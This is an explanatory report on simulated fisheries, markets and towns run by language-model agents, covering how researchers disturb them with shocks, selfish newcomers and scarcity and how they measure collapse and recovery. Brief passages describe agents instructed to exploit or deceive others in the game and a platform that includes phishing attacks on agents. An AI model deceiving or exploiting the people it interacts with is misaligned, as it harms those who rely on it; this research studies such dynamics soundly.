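# Simulated economies and societies of language-model agents as testbeds for shocks

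## What these simulations are and what counts as a shock

A society of language-model agents is a computer program that tracks the state of a small artificial world and repeatedly prompts a language model to decide what each inhabitant does next. The world may be a lake with five fishers, a row of competing shops or a town with wages and rents. Researchers build these worlds to study how groups of artificial agents share resources, trade and make rules. Some researchers then deliberately disturb the group, for example by killing half of the fish, and record whether it collapses or continues to function.

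A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, continues a text. On its own, it has no resources to manage, no income and no memory of earlier events. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effect and uses that feedback to adapt its actions. It divides a language-model agent into the model and the harness, the code around the model that writes its prompts, processes its answers and keeps track of the current state. A simulated society runs many such agents in one sandbox, an environment with its own rules where the agents' actions don't affect the outside world unless the designers connect the two.

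### One round, step by step

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation built to test cooperation. Its fishery has simple rules and will serve as an example throughout this report. Five fishers share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they catch as much as they choose, and the amount left then doubles, up to the 100-ton limit.

At the start of each month, the program stores a few numbers and a list of each fisher's memories, written as plain sentences. For each fisher, it turns these into text: the rules, the date, the tons of fish in the lake, a few memories, and the question of how much this fisher wants to catch. The model returns some reasoning and a number. Once the program has all five numbers, it subtracts the catches from the fish in the lake and doubles what remains. The fishers then exchange messages, which the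 model also writes, one speaker at a time. Finally, the program adds the catches and the conversation to each fisher's memories, and the next month begins. *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* (Chen, Badshah and colleagues, 2025) describes the same cycle in general terms: perception, reasoning, execution, communication and feedback.

In some simulations, the agents do not all act at the same time. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulates a town of 100 agents on the map of a lakeside district in Nepal. The world updates every simulated hour, and each agent wakes and acts at its own moment within the hour. The agents choose from 19 permitted actions, such as buying food, starting a shift or setting a price. Whatever the timing, an agent's only information is the text it receives through the harness. An experimenter can therefore change the world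 and leave the agents to find out, or announce a change that has not been made in the simulation.

### From a town to lakes, markets and larger societies

Much of this design goes back to Smallville, a simulated town in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023). Each of its 25 characters started from a one-paragraph description and had three things that a language model alone lacks.

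The first is observation. Everything an agent perceives goes into a memory stream, a dated list of sentences that soon grows too long for a prompt, so the program scores each entry and passes on only the best:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The program scales each term to run from 0 to 1. Recency fades by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the agent last retrieved the memory, which leaves about 43 per cent after a week. For importance the model itself rates the event from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up), and relevance measures how close the memory's meaning lies to the present situation. Reflection comes next. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, the program asks the model what larger conclusions follow from them, and it files the answers as new memories. For planning, the model drafts the day in five to eight pieces and then breaks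 these down into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes, which it can revise when something unexpected turns up. All three matter once an experimenter disturbs the world, because an agent reacts only to what it has perceived, and next week it acts on the event only if the scoring brings it back. (Verbs such as "remember" and "decide" are shorthand here, as Park and colleagues themselves point out about their own wording.)

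Users could already intervene in Smallville. If a user typed that the stove in a character's kitchen was burning, the character would notice and turn it off. But Smallville had no measure of whether the group succeeded or failed, and later designs included one.

Resource games borrow from economics the idea of a common-pool resource, a stock that many can draw on, that each withdrawal reduces for the others, and that may regrow. Fisheries and pastures are the usual examples. Such a stock creates a social dilemma, in which what benefits each member harms the group. Suppose five fishers share a lake that is well below the most fish it can hold, so the fish left in it double by next month. A fisher who takes one more ton now keeps all of it. If the fisher leaves it, it becomes two tons, but an equal share of those is only 0.4 tons. Someone who looks only one month ahead will therefore take the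 fish, and if all five do, the lake empties. For this setting, Piatti and colleagues kept the generative agents' memory and reflection but dropped their minute-by-minute plans.

Simulations of markets came next. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) has language-model agents compete for job listings in a simulated labour market. Populations also grew. *Eco3S* (2026) simulates 2,000 residents with jobs and wages, and a river that silts up. Regmi and colleagues ran their town for up to 26 simulated weeks.

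Chen and colleagues complained in 2025 that most of these worlds are too static, and that agents' response to rapid, discontinuous change "remains underexplored". Many of the experiments that do introduce such a change came later.

### Where an experimenter can intervene

There are four places to push.

- Resources. A late frost kills the blossom in an orchard that a whole village picks from. In a simulation the program simply deletes part of the stock.
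- Prices or costs, with demand as their close relative. A bakery's flour supplier doubles its price overnight. Regmi and colleagues worked on the demand side, by changing how many tourists arrive per hour.
- Messages. The phone network fails on the day that flatmates have to settle who pays the rent. An experimenter can block messages, alter them or insert new ones.
- The membership of the population. A household that never frees the washing machines moves into a building with a shared laundry room. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) reports an experiment of this type, in which four randomly chosen agents give way to adversarial ones at round 10 or round 20.

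Some platforms offer several kinds of shock. *Emergence World* (2026), a platform for long-running towns, lists sudden scarcity and infrastructure failure as well as phishing attacks on single agents.

Inserted text needs a little more care than the other three kinds of shock, because it may not correspond to any change in the simulated world. *EconAI* (2026) describes a simulated economy in which the experimenters added one event, the American declaration of a COVID-19 emergency, to every agent's prompt from March 2020 onward and changed no other parameter. Any effect on employment must then come from how the model interprets that sentence, which depends partly on what it learned about 2020 in training. A cut in the fish stock, by contrast, removes fish whether or not the agents understand why.

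Whether the text enters the agents' memory also matters. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), the experimenters added unrelated passages to the agents' prompts at intervals but kept them out of the stored history. A passage could therefore have a lasting effect only through what the agents wrote in response to it.

### Shock, sustained pressure and fixed condition

In this literature, "shock" refers to at least three designs, which are suited to different questions. In the lake example, suppose the five fishers each catch 10 tons a month, or 50 tons in all. The remaining 50 tons double, so the lake returns to 100 tons every month as long as nobody changes anything.

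A shock is a change that the experimenter makes during a run. For example, the experimenter kills half of the fish in month four, before anyone fishes. The loss happens all at once, and the group then has to deal with the smaller stock.

Sustained pressure is a disturbance that doesn't end. For example, one of the five agents catches 30 tons instead of 10 from month four on. Waiting won't help, so the other four must either catch less permanently or persuade the overfisher to cut back, if its instructions allow that.

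A fixed condition holds from the first round. In a fishing simulation, for example, the remaining fish stock might grow by half each month instead of doubling. That rate doesn't change during the run, and the experimenter compares the group with one whose stock doubles.

A further case has no outside disturbance, and the fishers each take 15 tons from the start. The table shows what happens to the lake in each case if nobody ever adjusts.

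| Tons of fish before the catch | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shock: half the fish die in month 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Sustained pressure: one overfisher from month 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Fixed condition: slow regrowth from the start | 100 | 75 | 37.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
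| No outside push: everyone takes 15 tons | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By month six, four of the five lakes are empty. A reader who saw only the final state could not tell whether a group had failed to adapt to a sudden loss or had never learned to fish sustainably.

Published papers do not always distinguish shocks from fixed conditions. The abstract by Regmi and colleagues describes a twelvefold tourist demand "shock", but the term refers to a comparison of runs with 0.5 arrivals per hour throughout and runs with 6 per hour throughout, which is a fixed condition in the sense used here. The same study also includes a true shock, in which arrivals step from low to high and back to low partway through the run. A hostile agent who belongs to the group from the first round is harder to classify, because it puts continuous pressure on the others but they have had no calm period to return to.

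### Collapse, resistance and recovery

A resource, market or population collapses when it falls below a level that the study or the environment's rules define as failure. In GovSim's lake that level is 5 tons of fish, and a stock that falls below it never recovers. A rule that makes failure permanent in this way is called an irreversible collapse rule. Another example is a rule that bars bankrupt agents from re-entering a simulated market.

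Such a rule affects what researchers can learn from a shock experiment. If the experimenter had killed 96 of the 100 tons of fish, the lake would have collapsed before the fishers could respond, and the result would have reflected the rule rather than their choices. Halving the stock leaves them decisions to make. The usual summary figure in these environments is the survival rate, the share of runs that reach the last round without collapse, which doesn't measure the condition of the surviving runs at the end.

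For that one needs finer terms. Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, define cooperative resilience as the ability to anticipate, resist, recover from and transform in response to events that harm collective well-being. Their measurement starts from a ratio, taken at every moment of the run:

R(t) = value in the disturbed run ÷ value in the undisturbed run

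Three moments divide the run: the disturbance, the worst point after it, and the end of the recovery period, which is usually the last round. Resistance is how well a group holds up between the disturbance and the worst point, and a group that resists well keeps R close to 1. Recovery is the return towards the level of the undisturbed run after the worst point.

In the lake, the experimenter makes R for the fish stock drop to 0.5 in month four whatever the agents do, so only what happens afterwards reflects their behavior. If all five agents cut their catch to 5 tons each, 25 tons remain and double to 50, and the stock stays at 50 indefinitely. The group has survived but not recovered. If everyone instead skips fishing for one month, the 50 tons double to 100 and the stock is back to normal in month five, but the agents earn nothing for a month. A study therefore has to name the quantity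 whose recovery it reports, since the fish stock and earnings can follow different paths in the same run.

A shrinking gap between newcomers and original members is weaker evidence, because the gap would also close if the original members sank to the newcomers' level. *Behavior is Not Enough* tracks both the gap and the other agents' response for five rounds after the adversarial agents enter. The second measurement is needed to tell whether the original members got worse.

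### Baseline runs and seeds

Suppose the fishers in the example had been taking 11 tons each per month, slightly too much. The lake would hold 100, 90, 70 and then 30 tons at the start of the first four months, and the fishers would empty it in the fourth by trying to take 55 tons between them. If half of the remaining fish died at the start of month four, the lake would still empty that month, but anyone who watched only this run would blame the die-off.

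A baseline run uses the same set-up without the disturbance, so it shows which changes would have happened anyway. Comparing the end of a disturbed run with its beginning can't separate those changes from the effects of the disturbance. For three of its research questions, *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) treats the change from the initial to the final state as the effect of placing five extremist agents in a population of 104. That holds only if the other agents would have stayed the same without the extremists. For a fourth question, the study uses a safer design and compares every round with the same population playing without extremists.

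The score also depends on the baseline. If each group is measured against its own undisturbed run, a group whose lake falls from 40 tons of fish to 36 scores 0.9, while one whose lake falls from 100 to 70 scores 0.7 despite having nearly twice as much fish left. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues wanted to compare different kinds of groups, so they replaced the separate baselines with a common one, built from the medians of all groups. This makes the scores comparable, but a group can now look more resilient just because it is better at harvesting.

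One baseline run and one disturbed run are not enough to isolate the effect of a shock, because two runs of the same set-up differ by chance. Researchers therefore repeat each condition with several seeds, the numbers that start a simulation's random draws, to see how much the outcome varies by chance alone. In the labour market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, chance affects the job listings, the budgets, the outcomes of tasks and the model's choice of words, and the default is ten independent runs. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) calls earlier studies' reliance on single runs a critical limitation and uses 30 runs of a simulated online forum that differ only in their seeds. The spread between runs is also worth reporting, because an early accident can change how a whole society develops.

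Fixing the model's settings does not make runs repeatable. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, repeated identical runs of coding agents and found that they diverged early, even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick its most likely next word. Rounding and the way servers batch requests are enough to change the pick when two words are almost equally likely. The study tested single agents working on software. In a society, every altered message also enters other agents' prompts, so there is little reason to expect more stability.

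Researchers can get more out of a limited number of runs by giving the baseline and the disturbed run the same seed and comparing them pair by pair. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, sets out the gain for n pairs, where Y₁ is the outcome with the intervention and Y₀ the outcome without it:

Var(paired estimate) = Var(independent estimate) − (2/n) · Cov(Y₁, Y₀)

If a lucky seed improves the results of both runs in a pair, their covariance is positive, and subtracting one result from the other removes the shared effect. With equal spread in both conditions and a correlation of 0.5, 20 paired runs give as precise an estimate as 40 unpaired ones. Sharma's derivation assumes that the seed fixes every source of chance, which is true of his simulator with its trained policies. With language models, the seed may fix the weather and the job listings while the wording of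 the answers still varies, so the correlation and the gain in precision will usually be smaller.

Regmi and colleagues paired their runs in this way and added a placebo, a second layout of the same town with every other setting and seed unchanged. If changing the layout moves an outcome as much as a treatment does, the change seen under the treatment cannot be attributed to it.

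## The shared fishery and the greedy newcomer

Piatti and colleagues built GovSim's lake to compare language models. They also used it to test what happens when a fisher instructed to act selfishly joins a group that has already shared the lake for three months.

### One month in GovSim

All five fishers receive the same instructions. A ton of fish earns a thousand dollars, and each fisher should aim for the highest income over many months. They choose their catches privately and at the same time. If they ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish ton by ton to randomly chosen fishers until the lake is empty. A scripted mayor then announces what everyone caught, and the fishers discuss it. The remaining fish double after this discussion. A run lasts 12 months unless the lake collapses first.

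The agents make their first catch before they can talk to each other, so a group can wipe out the lake's fish without any discussion, as happened with several of the weaker models.

GovSim has two more scenarios with the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds send flocks to a pasture with 100 hectares of grass. In the other, factory owners share a river, and every pallet of widgets pollutes one per cent of its water.

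### How much the group can take

The sustainability threshold is the largest total catch that leaves next month's stock no smaller than this month's:

f(t) = max { x : g(h(t) − x) ≥ h(t) }

Here h(t) is the stock before fishing in month t, x is the total catch, and g is the growth rule, which doubles what remains up to the limit. In this lake the threshold is half the stock, so it is 50 tons when the lake holds 100 and 40 tons when it holds 80.

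Suppose four fishers take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 20. They remove 60 of the 100 tons, and the remaining 40 double to 80. The table shows what can happen next.

| Total catch from month 2 on | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tons: nobody adjusts | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 tons: the overfisher goes back to 10 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 40 tons: the new threshold | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
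| 30 tons once, then 50 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the second row, the overfisher stops overfishing and everyone takes the 10 tons that used to be safe, yet the lake still empties, one month later than it would have with no change. A total catch of 40 tons a month only holds the stock steady, so the group has to take less than that for a while if the stock is to recover. The group gives up little if everyone joins in, since 30 tons followed by 50 equals two months at 40, and from then on it catches 10 tons more every month. But if the fifth fisher still takes 20 tons, the other four have only 10 tons to share in the month of recovery, or 2.5 each.

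Piatti and colleagues use six measures. The right-hand column applies them to the first row of the table above, counting from month one.

| Measure | Definition | In this run |
|---|---|---|
| Survival time | Months in which the stock is above 5 tons | 3 of 12 |
| Survival rate | Share of runs that last all 12 months | Counts as a failure |
| Gain | Catch per fisher over the run, at most 120 tons if nobody overfishes | 32 tons on average |
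| Efficiency | Total catch divided by 600 tons (12 months at 50) | 27% |
| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the fishers' total catches | About 90% |
| Over-usage | Share of individual catches above the threshold | 73% |

The Gini coefficient is a standard measure of inequality. With Rᵢ as the total catch of fisher i, equality among five fishers is

e = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| ÷ (2 · 5 · Σᵢ Rᵢ)

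Over-usage is harder to interpret. The published formula compares each catch with f(t), but the reported scores only make sense if each catch is compared with one fisher's share of f(t). In month one that share is 10 tons, and only the fifth fisher exceeds it. In month two the share drops to 8 tons, so the four who still take 10 also count as overusers. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish fishers who caused the decline from those who failed to respond to it.

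### The 2024 scores and later runs

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, all from 2024 or earlier, with five seeds in each scenario. With GPT-4o, the resource lasted until month 12 in 8 of 15 runs. It lasted that long in 7 runs with Claude 3 Opus, 6 with GPT-4-turbo, 3 with Qwen-110B and one with GPT-4. With the other ten models it never lasted until month 12, and with most of them it collapsed in the first month or two.

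The scenario's story strongly affected the results. GPT-4o saved the lake in all five runs, the river in two and the pasture in one. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves only fish, whereas the other scenarios link two quantities, such as sheep and grass. That explanation fits the GPT models but not Claude 3 Opus, which did best in the pasture, saving it in four of five runs, and lost the river every time.

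Knowing the sustainable threshold also did not ensure that an agent kept to it. Piatti and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the largest sustainable catch in the fishery, and it answered all 150 test questions correctly. But when they asked a single agent how much it would catch, without any discussion, it chose a sustainable amount 53 per cent of the time.

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery with three runs per setting. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo again lasted 12 months, and the smaller models again failed. DeepSeek-V3, a newer open-weights model, also lasted 12 months and caught 119 of the possible 120 tons per fisher. The over-usage scores aren't comparable between the two studies. Llama-2-7B emptied the lake in the first month in both, but its score was 45 per cent in the original study and 100 per cent in the reproduction.

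The 2024 ranking is out of date, but newer models still fail in some runs. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran eight newer models on an ordinary lake with an added minimum income, and 27.5 per cent of those runs failed even without a shortage. Samples also remain small. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still uses five runs per condition in its GovSim experiments with GPT-4.1, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B.

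### A selfish fifth member

Piatti and colleagues ran the newcomer experiment with GPT-4o. Four agents share the resource for three months, which gives them time to settle on a norm. A fifth joins in month four, knowing nothing about the earlier months. Its prompt describes someone who wants to expand a business, doesn't care whether any fish remain in the future and is willing to break rules. The arrival is a change during the run, and it becomes sustained pressure only if the newcomer keeps overfishing.

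| Without → with newcomer | All scenarios | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving runs | 8 → 5 of 15 | 5 → 5 of 5 | 1 → 0 of 5 | 2 → 0 of 5 |
| Survival rate (%) | 53.3 → 33.3 | 100 → 100 | 20 → 0 | 40 → 0 |
| Survival time (months) | 9.3 → 6.6 | 12 → 12 | 6.6 → 4.4 | 9.2 → 3.4 |
| Gain (tons or equivalent) | 66.0 → 34.8 | 71.4 → 81.0 | 57.9 → 11.5 | 68.8 → 12.0 |
| Equality (%) | 94.4 → 71.7 | 98.0 → 85.8 | 94.7 → 86.7 | 90.5 → 42.7 |
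| Over-usage (%) | 10.8 → 15.7 | 0.4 → 3.2 | 24.6 → 28.2 | 7.6 → 15.6 |

Efficiency over all scenarios fell from 55.0 to 31.3 per cent.

The survival rate fell by only three runs, from 8 of 15 to 5 of 15. If the newcomer made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide almost half the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.46). The newcomer may well have an effect, but 15 runs per condition are too few to show it in the survival rate.

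The fishery didn't lose a single run. One likely reason is that GPT-4o fished so cautiously in the first place. In the undisturbed runs each fisher caught about 6 tons a month on average, well below the safe 10. Four such fishers take 24 tons from a full lake, which leaves room for a newcomer to take 26 without shrinking the stock. The efficiency measure counts those unused fish as waste, but they may have protected the group. Gain in the fishery even rose. (The published table shows a fall, because its baseline row for the fishery repeats GPT-4-turbo's figures. The table above uses GPT-4o's own.)

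All of the lost runs come from the pasture and the river, and the newcomer cannot have caused every collapse in the river. The five river runs survived an average of 3.4 months, so at least one must have ended by the end of month three, before the newcomer had produced any widgets. Such a run should be counted among the collapses that agents cause without an outside shock.

Equality fell in every scenario, partly because a newcomer who arrives in month four has three fewer months to earn. If all five fishers took exactly 10 tons in every month they were present, the newcomer would end with 90 tons and the others with 120, and equality would be about 96 per cent. The fishery's score of 85.8 is well below that, so the newcomer probably took more than its share in that scenario. In runs that collapse soon after the arrival, the missing months lower the score far more, which makes it hard to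 interpret.

### Talking the newcomer down

Piatti and colleagues also describe a run that went well. The newcomer made a large catch in month four and smaller ones in the following months. They attribute this decrease to the discussions with the original members.

A published excerpt illustrates such a conversation, although it is labeled GPT-4, not GPT-4o. The newcomer, Luke, has caught 40 of the month's 80 tons, and 20 tons remain in the lake. John, one of the locals, says he is worried and asks Luke to consider a different strategy, but nobody threatens Luke or proposes a penalty. Luke admits to having been aggressive, says he is open to a more balanced approach, and proposes a meeting to plan it.

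Surprisingly, an agent instructed to ignore the future gives in to a polite request. The prompt may have been weak, or the model's general tendency to agree with people may have outweighed it.

The lake is still at risk after Luke consents. The 20 tons double to 40, but if all five fishers now went back to 10 tons each, they would need 50. Even to hold the stock at 40, they would have to limit themselves to 4 tons each. So besides persuading the newcomer, the original members have to cut their own catch to repair damage they didn't cause.

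### The prompt or the arrival?

Piatti and colleagues changed more than one thing at once. The group has four members instead of five for the first three months. The newcomer is selfish and also has no information about the group's agreements. The four locals also have a new prompt, with an instruction to care about their village and its people that the baseline groups never received. That instruction could make them more protective of the resource or more patient with the newcomer.

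A control group with a neutral newcomer would help separate these effects. A fifth agent with the standard instructions would join in month four, and the locals would keep their new prompt. If survival and equality fell just as far, the arrival alone would explain the declines. Piatti and colleagues did not run this control, so the effects of the newcomer's selfishness can't be separated from those of unfamiliarity.

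Curvo and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They mixed models within one group from the first month, so the mix was a fixed condition. Every agent got the standard instructions, but one ran on GPT-4o-mini, which overfishes without being told to. In an excerpt from a group with DeepSeek-V3, the GPT-4o-mini agent has taken 20 tons while the others took about 10. DeepSeek-V3 proposes 10 tons for everyone, and the GPT-4o-mini agent agrees.

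The outcome depended on the other four agents. Groups with four DeepSeek-V3 agents survived in all three runs. Groups with four GPT-4-turbo agents collapsed in all three, after 3.7 months on average, even though GPT-4o-mini reduced its catch there too. This is plausibly because, after one month of overfishing, a return to 10 tons each empties the lake in month four (second row of the first table above). Curvo and colleagues report that the stronger agents went below their usual catch when they had to, and attribute the failures to the first month's losses. Only one run in three survived with three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two overfishers, and none survived with three or four overfishers.

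So ordinary overfishing can do serious damage without any selfish prompt, even after the overfisher has reformed. Deliberate defection appears to be worse. In *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025), agents in the same environment follow uncooperative strategies, such as greedy exploitation or deception, that are planned over several turns and adapted to the other agents. Cooperative groups lasted all 12 rounds without over-usage, while the uncooperative strategies led to collapse within one to seven rounds, with over-usage between 17 and 80 per cent. The 2024 newcomer had a selfish attitude but no plan for answering objections, which may be why it was so easy to persuade.

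### What if everybody did that?

Piatti and colleagues also tried to prevent collapse by adding one sentence to each agent's memory. It states that the stock will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a certain number of tons, which the program sets to the current threshold per fisher. They call this universalization, after the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way.

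Averaged over models and scenarios, the sentence raised survival time by 4 months and gain by 29 units. In the fishery, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3-70B went from collapsing in the first month to surviving 12 months in every run. GPT-4o survived in all 15 of its runs with the sentence, compared with 8 of 15 without it. Fisher's test gives p ≈ 0.006 for that difference, so 15 runs are enough to support this result, though they were too few for the newcomer result. Curvo and colleagues confirmed the improvement for several models in the fishery, including GPT-4o-mini, which went from 1 month to 12. However, Llama-3-70B still lost the pasture in the first month, even with the sentence.

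It is unclear whether moral reasoning is responsible, because the sentence contains the answer to the arithmetic problem, and models that could calculate the threshold themselves tended to survive longer in the original tests. A prompt with the question "what if everyone did this?" but no number would be a fairer test.

*Kant-Q* (2026) applies the same principle without language models. In a copy of the fishery, simple learning programs each choose an action on the assumption that all five will take it. The rule works well there because no program can break it, and each catches the full 120 tons. Programs that learn from the group's total catch average only 113 tons and share the catch unequally, with an equality of 0.70.

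Piatti and colleagues did not test the added sentence in a group with a greedy newcomer, and there are reasons to doubt that it would be enough there. At a stock of 80 tons, the sentence gives a figure of 8 tons per fisher, which holds the lake at 80 but doesn't restore it. The sentence also led GPT-4o to take nearly the whole safe catch (117 tons per fisher instead of 71), which leaves little margin to absorb a greedy fifth member's catch.

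### Leaders and written norms

Other follow-ups change who has influence over the group. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added elections to the fishery. Eight agents play six rounds. In each round, each candidate publishes a policy, the voters elect one candidate, and everybody then fishes privately as before. The winner's policy goes into every agent's prompt, but no agent has to follow it. The remaining stock is multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3, which makes the lake less predictable than the original.

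Over all models and settings, groups with elected leaders survived 128.6 per cent longer than groups without leaders, and their total catch was 55.4 per cent higher. For GPT-4o with instructions to be truthful, the results over ten seeds per population were:

| Group of eight GPT-4o agents | Surviving runs | Mean survival (of 6 rounds) | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 0% | 1.9 | 0.76 |
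| Elected leader, three populations combined | 63% | 4.5 | 0.79 |
| Permanent prosocial leader | 90% | 5.8 | 0.97 |
| Permanent competitive leader | 0% | 1.1 | 0.78 |

A prosocial leader's prompt gives weight to the group's reward as well as the leader's own, while a competitive leader tries to do better than the others. The competitive leader took about 35 tons per round. Groups without a leader also lost every run, so the survival rate can't show how much harm a competitive leader added, but survival time fell from 1.9 rounds without a leader to 1.1 with a competitive one.

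The voters mostly picked candidates who favored the group, and competitive candidates often received no votes at all. Candidates who lost kept fishing, however. In the populations that included a competitive candidate, that candidate took about 11 tons a round, well above the 6.25 tons that is sustainable on average from a full lake. With GPT-4o, those populations survived in half of their runs, compared with 90 per cent for the population without a competitive member. This pattern didn't appear with GPT-4.1 in groups of 20, where the most competitive population survived every time.

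It isn't clear that voting caused the improvement. The groups with elections had four candidates with assigned characters, several of them considerate, while the groups without leaders had only neutral members. For GPT-4o under truthful instructions, a permanent prosocial leader also did at least as well as any of the elected arrangements. Comparing elections with a lottery among the same four candidates would isolate the effect of voting. Elections can let a group replace a bad leader, which a group with a permanent competitive leader cannot do.

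Two further variants change the rules that all the fishers share in the original lake. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) introduces a commons in which one agent has the formal right to take everything that is left. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) gives the fishers written norms, adapted from the United Nations' code of conduct for responsible fisheries, and lets them report one another. It also starts with a round of conversation, so the group can agree on a limit before the first catch.

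## Commons in which the resource becomes too small

In GovSim's original fishery, the lake regrows enough fish for everyone, and groups that deplete it have taken more than they needed. The problem is harder when the resource regrows less than its users need to stay in the simulation. Moderate use is then not enough, and the group has to live on savings, cut its needs or lose members.

### A lake that shrinks during the run

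Rehm modified GovSim's lake so that it can become too small for the agents that fish it. Each of the five agents needs 7 tons of fish a round, or 35 tons in total. An agent that catches less makes up the difference from its savings, and if its savings run out, it starves and leaves the game for good. The lake always starts full at 100 tons, and in the standard version its capacity stays at that level. In the version called duress, capacity falls by up to 15 tons a round until it reaches 65, and in the fatal version it falls to 56. It then stays at that level until the run ends after round 12.

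next stock = min(next capacity, 2 × (stock − total catch))

The sustainable catch from a full lake is therefore still half its capacity.

| Version | Final capacity | Sustainable catch per round | Need of five agents | Agents it can feed permanently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 50 | 35 | 7 |
| Duress | 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 4 |
| Fatal | 56 | 28 | 35 | 4 |

Under duress, the supply averages exactly 35 tons a round over 12 rounds, so all five agents can survive if they waste nothing and save enough of the large early catches to cover the later shortage. Rehm designed the fatal lake so that harvesting alone cannot support all five.

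If five agents each take only the 7 tons they need from a full lake of 56 tons, the remaining 21 tons double to 42. In the next round the agents take another 35 tons, and the 7 that remain double to 14, which feeds two agents. Four agents would take 28 tons each round, and the other 28 would double back to 56.

The runs with GPT-5.4 Mini came close to this pattern. On the standard lake, its agents averaged exactly 35 tons a round and all survived every run. On the fatal lake, all five runs in which the agents could only fish and talk ended after seven rounds, although the agents caught no more than they needed on average.

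The falling capacity is a shock that arrives in steps and then becomes sustained pressure. The stock can never return to 100 tons, so the group can adapt but cannot recover in the sense used here. The agents can find out the current capacity, and one of their laws contains the note "28 for capacity 56". However, the prompts that ask them for new laws include a fixed description of the game that still gives the capacity as 100 tons, which may have confused some of them.

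### Laws written as programs

The agents can fish and talk in all of the main runs, and in half of them they can also make laws that bind everybody. The elected leaders in Faulkner and colleagues' fishery could only issue advisory policies.

After the catch and the discussion, each agent may propose one law as a short Python function. The function can change a few entries in the simulation's records: catch limits, savings, a common treasury, the penalty for breaking a limit, and whether an agent is still in the game. Setting this last entry to False exiles the agent.

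The program then tests the law on a copy of the current state. An automatic checker rejects a law that creates or destroys savings, sets a catch limit too low for an agent to survive, or removes everyone. The author sees the error and has up to two attempts to fix it. Each valid law goes on the ballot with a one-sentence summary, which the model also writes, and a list of the law's immediate effects. If a majority votes for it, the law runs every round until the agents amend or repeal it.

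### Forty runs per version

Rehm tested eight models with five seeds each. The main measure is intact survival, meaning the run reaches round 12 and no one starves. Exile doesn't count as starvation, so a group that exiles four of its five members can still count as intact.

| Lake and rules | Intact survival | Runs that reach round 12 with at least one agent | Mean number of agents left |
|---|---|---|---|
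| Standard, no laws | 52.5% | 72.5% | 3.1 |
| Standard, laws | 75.0% | 85.0% | 4.0 |
| Duress, no laws | 5.0% | 20.0% | 0.5 |
| Duress, laws | 5.0% | 22.5% | 0.6 |
| Fatal, no laws | 0.0% | 20.0% | 0.5 |
| Fatal, laws | 2.5% | 25.0% | 0.5 |
| Fatal, laws and extended reasoning | 27.5% | 37.5% | 0.8 |
| Fatal, one agent enacts laws alone | 15.0% | 27.5% | 0.5 |
| Fatal, laws and 100 tons in the treasury | 27.5% | 32.5% | 1.4 |

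On the standard lake, 30 of 40 runs survived intact with laws, compared with 21 of 40 without them. When runs with the same model and seed are paired, 12 pairs survived intact only with laws and 3 only without them (p = .035). But Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the p-value to .211, so the improvement is plausible but could be chance. The results also differed by model. With laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no intact runs to four of five, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one.

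Whether the lake lasts is a poor guide to whether the agents survive. Without laws, Mistral Large 3 never overfished and kept the standard lake going for 12 rounds in all five runs, but some agents starved in every run and an average of 1.6 were left. Under duress, the lake also lasted 12 rounds in every run, again with an average of 1.6 agents left. The shrinking lake could support the survivors because most of the agents were gone.

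Under scarcity, laws alone made no measurable difference. Adding either extended reasoning or a stocked treasury brought intact survival on the fatal lake to 11 of 40 runs in each case. Extended reasoning has the models write out longer deliberations before they propose and vote. All 11 groups that succeeded with it reduced their membership. A stocked treasury gives the group 100 tons of savings at the start, which only a law can release. Ten of the 11 groups that succeeded with it kept all five members.

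A lake with a capacity of 56 falls short by 7 tons a round, so the treasury's 100 tons would cover the gap for 14 rounds, which is longer than the whole run. Yet 29 of 40 groups failed to use it well enough. Qwen 3.5 Flash succeeded in all five runs with the treasury and in none with extended reasoning, where its runs lasted 2.8 rounds on average. GPT-5.4 Nano succeeded in no runs with the treasury and in three with extended reasoning. Five runs per model are few, but the groups behind the equal averages clearly differed greatly.

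Letting one agent enact laws alone helped less, and the improvement could be due to chance (p = .062). Those agents enacted 3.3 laws per run, while groups with extended reasoning enacted 10.6, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the vote.
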